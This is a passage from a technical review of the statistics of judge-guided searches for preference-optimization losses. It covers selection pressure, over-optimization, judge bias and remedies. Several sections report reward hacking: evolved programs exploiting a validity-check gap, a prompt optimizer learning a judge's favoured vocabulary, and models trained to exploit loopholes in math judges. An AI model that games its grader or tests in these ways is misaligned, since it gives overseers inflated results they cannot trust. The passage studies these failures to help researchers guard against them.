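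Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example from the same paper, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator makes large random errors on cases within one standard deviation of the average and none on the rest. The highest scores then go to middling cases, and selection cannot push average quality above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better of the middling cases are more likely to pass a high threshold.)

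### How hard a search of 100 pushes

One measure of selection pressure is the KL divergence between the candidates that a search returns and the candidates that the proposer would write anyway. Let u be a candidate's position in the score ranking of all possible proposals, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random proposal is equally likely to have any value of u, while the best of n has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between these two distributions is

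KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 100 candidates, the formula gives 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 3.6 nats equal about 5.2 bits. Ties between scores can make the true value lower, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the formula as an upper bound.

The pressure limits how much bias a search can pick up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the fact that K nats of selection can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Picking the top scorer comes close to this limit when the score measures that quantity exactly:

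| Number of candidates | Pressure in nats | Largest possible gain | Gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations. If the judge's bias is normally distributed, searching a hundred times as many candidates increases the bias that the search can select by only about half.

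These figures assume that the proposer doesn't use the scores. Pressure builds much faster when each proposal starts from an earlier winner. Suppose a search generates ten variations of its current loss, keeps the best, and repeats this ten times. Each round applies 1.4 nats of pressure, so the whole search can apply up to 14 with the same 100 candidates. If every variation changes some trait by a random step and the score measures that trait exactly, the ten rounds move the trait by about 15 typical steps, compared with 2.5 for a single round of 100.

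A new loss can inherit both quality and judge bias from its parent, but it doesn't inherit luck, because every training run draws fresh noise. Bias can therefore build up over a long iterative search, making it a greater risk relative to noise. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which one candidate with an inflated score becomes the main parent and spreads its flaw through the rest of the search.

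The DiscoPOP search probably fell between these two patterns. GPT-4 built PADLL on an earlier proposal, but its next three proposals all scored far below PADLL. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement grows no faster than √(ln n), even when the proposer adapts. They assume that the judge's errors still average zero given everything the proposer has seen, which no longer holds if the proposer learns what the judge overrates.

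Training a model directly on a judge's grades differs from searching for a loss because each grade changes the model slightly, and the changed model writes the next answers. In one such experiment, Lyu and colleagues rewarded 76,800 separate answers in a single run. The DiscoPOP judge gave about 16,000 grades in total, but GPT-4 received only about 100 averages. The KL divergences in nats are not comparable either, because they measure a shift in which losses the search returns, but in direct training they measure a shift in what the model writes. Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by KL divergence even when both act on answers, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n selection for a similar effect.

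### Over-optimized reward models

The classic evidence that too much optimization lowers quality comes from the same 2022 paper. To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human readers. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers then optimized answers for a high score from a small model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score R followed these curves:

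- For best-of-n selection, R = d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). Larger proxies had a smaller β for best-of-n, so their curves bent down later. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

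The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If the peak were at 100 candidates, increasing the number to 10,000 would lose about a quarter of the gain. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a peak. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the small model learned from.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models and 600 to 300,000 labelled pairs. The highest quality selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so each further improvement took many times more data. A prompted judge does not learn its task from a small set of pairs, so its errors may set in at a different point.

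Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each loss. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When β allowed large movements, most models performed best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO and SLiC, and a length penalty did not prevent the decline.

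In that study, GPT-4 stood in for the readers, and the training loss was the flawed proxy. A judge-guided search could help avoid this problem, because a loss that trains its model past the peak gets a lower score, but only if the judge detects the damage.

### Longer searches scored by programs

None of the recent studies of longer searches looked for preference losses. Several searched for other kinds of program and calculated the score with code, so judge bias did not affect the scores.

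*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three search methods on five tasks, running each method 40 times with 200 proposals per run. The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On one task, EvoX had the worst average result per run of the three methods, but the best of its 40 runs beat the best run of either other method.

On a scheduling task, the top program from a method called AdaEvolve scored about four times as high as any earlier result. The program left most of the work undone, which the validity check did not test for. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced programs that exploited this gap, so one run would have had a 5% chance of revealing it and three runs a 15% chance. The two runs also inflate AdaEvolve's single-run average, which is 4,766, compared with about 4,200 for each of the other methods. If both scored about 21,000, the other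 38 averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last instead of first.

Each evaluation on this task used a randomly drawn workload, so Oved and colleagues rescored every run's best program to remove that noise. Rescoring could not fix the gap in the validity check that caused a rare, very large error like the one in the invented example above. Similar problems have occurred in other searches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used an evolutionary search to design classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The gains on test data were smaller than the search results had suggested, and the researchers report unintentional reward hacking. Reward hacking also occurred in *MadEvolve* (2026), a search for cosmology algorithms, and stopped after the researchers changed the metric.

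### Selection and training with a judge

When a judge selects among answers, the results differ even at low selection pressure. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges picked the best of up to 40 answers, a selection pressure of at most 2.7 nats. A separate model graded the chosen answers, and their average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. That grader belongs to the same model family as one of the two judges, so shared bias may explain some of the gain.

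*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used unit tests to check whether programs were correct. Picking the best of 16, a selection pressure of only 1.8 nats, was enough to make some judges overstate correctness by a wide margin. A small change to the instructions turned judges based on Llama and Mistral from too strict to far too lenient, so the number of nats is a poor predictor of whether a judge will stay accurate under selection.

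*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compared prompts found by two search methods that both used Llama 3.3 as the judge. The better method kept its lead when judges from other model families rescored the outputs. This suggests that the difference between the methods was real, although both could still have exploited biases that the judges share.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a clear failure from commercial use. A prompt optimizer learned to make a document-review system use the judge's favoured vocabulary in its explanations. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. This single-author field report used small test sets and one run per figure. The test sets with judged explanations had at most 19 cases, and no single set that small can produce both percentages, so the two measurements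 probably covered different numbers of cases.

The optimization runs in that report typically lasted about five rounds, far fewer than the 100 candidates in the DiscoPOP search. But the system showed a language model the failed cases and the verdicts on them, which reveal much more about what a judge rewards than an average score does. A search over losses that gave its proposer individual grades and comments might therefore go wrong more easily than a much longer search that gave only averages.

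Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied gradient training against judges that checked answers to mathematics problems. The judges sometimes accepted certain kinds of worthless reply as correct. The researchers defined the exposure of each kind as how often the untrained model wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Twelve of their 36 main runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the kind of reply with the highest exposure. The kind that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs.

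The researchers had deliberately taught the model to produce these replies occasionally. Without that step, the replies were so rare that no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. The experiment also used only one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. In the main runs, exploitation set in only after the judge had rewarded a reply pattern at least 234 times, whereas a single candidate that exploits the judge is enough in a search that keeps the top scorer.

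If exposure works similarly in a search over losses, length and formatting biases are the most likely to matter first. They raise grades much less than fooling the judge completely does, but many losses change the length and formatting of replies, so even a search of 100 candidates has many chances to select for these changes. Searching thousands would mainly add the risk of finding a rare loss with a much larger effect on the judge.

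## Fitness scores and selection procedures that resist these errors

Lu and colleagues could have cut the noise in their final comparison by more than half for about 40% of the cost of their search. Judge bias is harder to reduce, because judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A few searches use no judges, but they optimize something other than conversation.

### Retraining the finalists

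One training run in the DiscoPOP search takes 30 minutes on eight GPUs, or 4 GPU-hours, so training 100 candidates takes about 400 GPU-hours. Training each candidate five times would take 2,000. Training only the seven listed losses five more times, with new seeds, would take 140 GPU-hours, plus 20 for five runs of DPO. These figures don't include generating and grading answers. Averaging five runs reduces the noise by more than half, for example from 0.10 to 0.045.

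The same 140 GPU-hours would be enough for 35 more candidates. Under the normal model behind the earlier shrinkage estimates, with noise of 0.10, those candidates would raise the winner's expected true quality by only about 0.01 points. Retraining the seven finalists and choosing the one with the best average score would raise it by about 0.07, compared with trusting DBAQL's score. Both gains would be smaller if quality has a ceiling near DPO's level.

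Proving that a finalist beats DPO takes more runs than choosing among the finalists. A conventional power calculation gives the number of runs per loss needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead at the 5% significance level. With noise e per run and a true lead of d, that number is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (e/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (e/d)²

Here 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors, and 0.84 more are needed for the 80% chance. The results for the measured leads of DBAQL and DiscoPOP are:

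| Noise per run | Runs per loss, lead of 0.09 (DBAQL) | GPU-hours, including DPO | Runs per loss, lead of 0.028 (DiscoPOP) | GPU-hours, including DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 | 48 | about 60 | 480 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 160 | about 200 | 1,600 |
| 0.16 | 50 | 400 | about 510 | 4,100 |

These numbers are about twice the earlier estimates of ten and a hundred runs for noise of 0.10. With the earlier numbers of runs, the expected lead is exactly two standard errors, so about half of experiments would measure a smaller lead by chance.

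The first row relies on the gap between just two DPO models, so it may be too optimistic. The measured leads are also probably inflated. After shrinkage with noise of 0.055, DBAQL's lead is 0.063, which takes 12 runs per loss to detect. DiscoPOP's lead is 0.007, which takes nearly a thousand runs per loss, and a lead that small would hardly be worth detecting.

### More questions and paired comparisons

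Training with more seeds does not reduce the error that comes from using only 80 questions. Suppose the true gap between two losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across questions (nobody has measured this). The choice of 80 questions then adds a standard error of 0.5/√80 = 0.056, so a lead of 0.09 is only 1.6 standard errors even with unlimited training runs. Detecting that lead with 80% power would take about 240 questions, and a lead of 0.028 would take 2,500.

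Evaluating candidates on more questions requires no extra training, only more answers and grades. Scoring 100 candidates on MT-Bench takes 16,000 grades, and scoring them on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions would take 80,500 comparisons.

A paired comparison estimates the candidate's lead over DPO more precisely from the same questions. The experimenter subtracts DPO's grade from the candidate's on each question and calculates the standard error from the differences. The average lead stays the same, but the standard error no longer includes the variation between easy and hard questions. If the two models' grades have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing gives the same precision with half as many questions. The only extra requirement is to keep the individual grades.

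A judge can also compare two answers directly instead of grading each separately. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tried both methods on 7,000 pairs of answers with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9% tied. Picking the answer with the higher score achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over picking at random, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%.

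Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both percentages. The advantage of direct comparison also disappeared in a test with four answers per question and a fixed token budget. Ties do less harm in an average over many questions than in a choice between two answers, so a search over losses would probably gain less from direct comparison. Direct comparison brings back position bias, so the judge would have to see each pair in both orders or in a random order.

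### Hu and Tang's tests of remedies

Hu and Tang tested two kinds of remedy for reusing the selection set in their loops, where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The first leaves the loop alone and corrects its report. At the end, the experimenter scores the starting instruction and the current one on questions that the loop never used for selection. For 151 loops with 16 selection questions, the errors in the reported gain were as follows, in percentage points:

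| How the gain was estimated | Extra evaluations | Average bias | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection scores | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same scores, shrunk | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The check with 64 questions adds a tenth to the loop's roughly 1,280 evaluations. The remaining error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2. Shrinkage needs no extra evaluations, but it removed too much of the gain on one task and too little on the other two, and these errors cancelled out on average. With 256 selection questions, the scores the loops reported were off by only 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the check with 64 questions. A small untouched set is therefore most useful when the selection set is also small.

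The second kind of remedy is a stricter rule for accepting changes. Hu and Tang compared three such rules with the ordinary one, which accepts any change that scores higher:

- A significance test accepts a change only if its advantage is unlikely to be chance.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.
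- A Bayesian rule shrinks the measured gain, using pilot runs to judge how good a typical rewrite is.

The strict rules blocked useful changes as well as harmful ones, and none of them improved whole runs. With 16 selection questions, the significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, and its final gains on the TREC task were 7 and 12 points smaller for the two models. Select-then-confirm reduced harmful changes from 19 out of 69 to 5 out of 31, but its runs ended 1.6 points lower on average (standard error 1.2). Runs with the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower (standard error 1.1).

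This suggests being lenient during a search over losses and strict when choosing and reporting a winner. GPT-4 built PADLL on a proposal that had scored slightly below DPO, and a rule that discarded every loss without a proven lead might have prevented that.

### A three-way split

A three-way split uses separate questions and separate training runs for the search, the final choice and the report. Applied to the DiscoPOP search, it could look like this:

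| Stage | Questions | Training runs | GPU-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | First set | One for each of 100 candidates | 400 | Seven finalists |
| Final choice | Second set | Five new ones for each finalist | 140 | One winner |
| Report | Third set | 20 new ones each for the winner and DPO | 160 | The winner's lead over DPO |

The third stage is necessary because the second also picks the highest score. With noise of 0.10 per run, the best of seven equally good finalists would have a five-run average about 0.06 points too high. The reported scores therefore have to come from new models and new questions, not from the second stage.

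Lu and colleagues in effect merged the last two stages, since they used the same tests to select DiscoPOP and to report its performance. The DiscoGen tasks, with their hidden data sets, come closer to fully separating the stages.

The third set can serve as a test only once. If the winner fails there and the researchers try the runner-up on the same questions, they are using the set to choose, and they need a fourth set for the results they report. For a fair comparison, they should also tune DPO's β on the first or second set.

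A three-way split removes the inflation caused by selection but not judge bias, which affects every stage if the same judge grades all three sets.

### Length-controlled fitness

A search could use a length-controlled win rate as its fitness score. If the seven losses listed in the DiscoPOP results were ranked by their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval, AQFL would have come first against GPT-4 and DiscoPOP first against the SFT model. DBAQL, the winner on MT-Bench, would have come sixth against GPT-4 and last against the SFT model. Length control would therefore have avoided a poor choice in DBAQL, but it would not have guaranteed a good one, since AQFL did no better than the SFT model on summaries.

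Length control also adds error, because the regression has to estimate the effect of length separately for every candidate. Recording the average length of each candidate's answers takes almost no effort and would at least show which gains might be due to length.

### Panels of judges

In the DiscoPOP search, a judge from a model family unrelated to GPT-4 would have weakened the link between the training data and the grades. Averaging several judges might also cancel some of their biases. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tested a panel of smaller models from different families and found that the panel's rankings matched Chatbot Arena's more closely than the single judges' rankings did, including GPT-4's.

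How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If J judges have errors of equal size and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r, the error of their average, relative to that of one judge, is

√(1/J + (1 − 1/J) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which gives:

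| Judges | Relative error if independent | Relative error with a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.63 |

The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. On two other data sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

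These tasks have little in common with grading a travel blog post, and some of the shared mistakes may be on sentences that people also find ambiguous. But Kohli found almost the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges chose between two answers to a prompt. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports a similar pattern in judgments of style. On Chatbot Arena data, seven judges all differed from human raters in the same direction on text length, and likewise on bold text. Four of the seven were OpenAI models, so the group was less varied than its size suggests.

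In the earlier example of a search over 100 losses, quality made up 0.23 points of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate, and judge bias made up 0.08. A panel of nine judges whose biases towards losses had a correlation of 0.39 would halve the bias part to 0.04 but raise the quality part only to 0.25. The panel would need nine times as many grades. It would also average out some grading noise, which this calculation ignores, but training noise would still limit the search.

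Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement within a panel is a poor warning sign of error. They split each judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part of its own. Averaging J judges divides the variance of the individual part by J and leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the judges reflects only the individual part, so a panel that agrees on every answer may have no error or may share a large one.

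In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and only about 3% of the answers were correct. Five automated judges scored the answers, and a program picked the answer to each problem with the highest average score. On the 120 test problems, the panel's pick was correct 10.0% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer 36.7% of the time. The panel beat an average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated quality less. No weighting of the judges was reliably better than a plain average.

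Detecting an error that the judges share requires an outside measure, but an error in that measure looks the same as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. This is hard to do for open-ended questions. When they used two models from different families, the rank correlation between the measures was 0.42 on mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

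### Choosing a judge that can separate close candidates

Since the best single judge often matches a panel, finding that judge may be a better use of effort. A judge's overall correlation with a trusted measure is a poor guide for choosing one. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four answers, all from similar Llama models, to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Across all the answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Yet picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random pick. It found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

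The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. GPT-5 and the reference scores agreed that some prompts led to worse answers than others, which does not help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the similar answers. (The reference scores came from an earlier project and are themselves only an approximation of quality.)

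In this test, on a sample of 500 prompts, the share of the possible improvement achieved with each judge ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2.

Landesberg accepts overall correlations for ranking whole models, which is what a search over losses does. All candidates answer the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel. But the warning about easy comparisons still applies, because AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena comes from models that differ widely in quality. A more useful check would be to have people compare answers from models trained with different losses, then measure how often each judge agrees with them, corrected for chance with a statistic such as the kappa that Norman and colleagues use.

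### Searching with a simulated robot

A search that can calculate its fitness score exactly needs no judge. Alfano and colleagues ran such a search with their simulated walking robot. They trained on 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, ranked by a formula based on the true reward, and used small neural networks to define the loss. At each step of the search, a program created 256 variations of the current loss, trained a robot controller with each, and measured the controller's average reward over 100 walks. It then adjusted the loss in the direction that had raised the reward.

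Training a controller is cheap enough to repeat, so each figure below is the average reward of 25 separately trained controllers:

| Preference data | DPO | Best existing method | Best discovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3,528 | 3,683 | 3,931 |
| Walks of mixed quality | 2,766 | 3,117 | 3,627 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 3,082 | 3,162 | 3,834 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 1,519 | 2,049 | 3,417 |

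The discovered losses lead DPO by 4 to 12 standard errors, so luck in training can explain very little of the difference. DiscoPOP's lead on MT-Bench is probably less than one standard error.

The losses did not transfer well to language models. When the search had to keep DPO's logistic function, it rediscovered variants of two existing losses, DPO and CPO (contrastive preference optimization), and the CPO variants performed about as well as CPO. The losses with a freely learned shape, which had worked best for the robot, did poorly. Besides over-optimization, Alfano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the learned curves were irregular outside the range from −14 to −8, where all the robot's log probabilities fell.

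Alfano and colleagues took an idea, rather than a formula, from their search on a simulated robot and used it to design TA-MPO by hand. The search was reliable because the reward in simulation was known exactly, but that reward could not show whether TA-MPO was any good for conversation. They therefore needed a language-model judge to test it on chat, where its apparent gain over DPO depended on answer length.

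### Searching with routes and schedules

*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write preference losses for planning problems, such as finding a short route through many cities or scheduling jobs on machines. A neural network builds many solutions to each problem, and a program calculates each solution's objective value, such as the length of a route. Any two solutions with different values form a preference pair whose label is certain. The search first looks for a loss to apply to each pair, then for a formula that gives some pairs more weight than others.

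The fitness score is the reduction in cost relative to a network trained with a standard preference loss on the same data for the same time. To limit computation, the search tests each candidate loss in two short training runs, one starting from an untrained network and one from a partly trained network. The second run guards against selecting losses that help only early in training.

Before any training, each candidate has to pass several automatic checks. One swaps the better and worse solutions and requires the loss to push the model in the opposite direction. Another multiplies all the costs by a constant and requires the loss to stay nearly the same. Checks like these would take just as little compute in a search for chat losses. The simplest would require the loss to slope downward at ρ = 0, as Tang and colleagues recommend. Without training a model, this check would have rejected at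 least two of the 14 scored losses in the DiscoPOP log: the miscoded label smoothing and the loss that starts at its minimum. It would also have rejected DiscoPOP, whose loss rises at ρ = 0.

Gu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four kinds of problem, froze the winning losses, and trained new networks with them on the original problem size and two others. The discovered losses gave lower costs than the handwritten preference losses in all 12 settings. For delivery routes with 1,000 customers, the cost was 3.4% above that of a strong conventional solver, compared with 7.0% for the best handwritten loss. For the largest job-scheduling problem, the figures were much closer, at 7.64% for the discovered loss and 7.70% for the best handwritten one. The main tables have no error bars, so the smallest differences may be noise.

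These losses would be hard to use for dialogue. The one discovered for city routes depends on how much two routes differ in length, and on how length varies among all the solutions to the same problem. A typical pair of chat answers has only a label for which is better, so a reward model or a judge would probably have to supply the missing numbers. Gu and colleagues also argue that each kind of planning problem needs its own loss. If even routes and schedules need different losses, success on either is weak evidence that a loss would work for chat.
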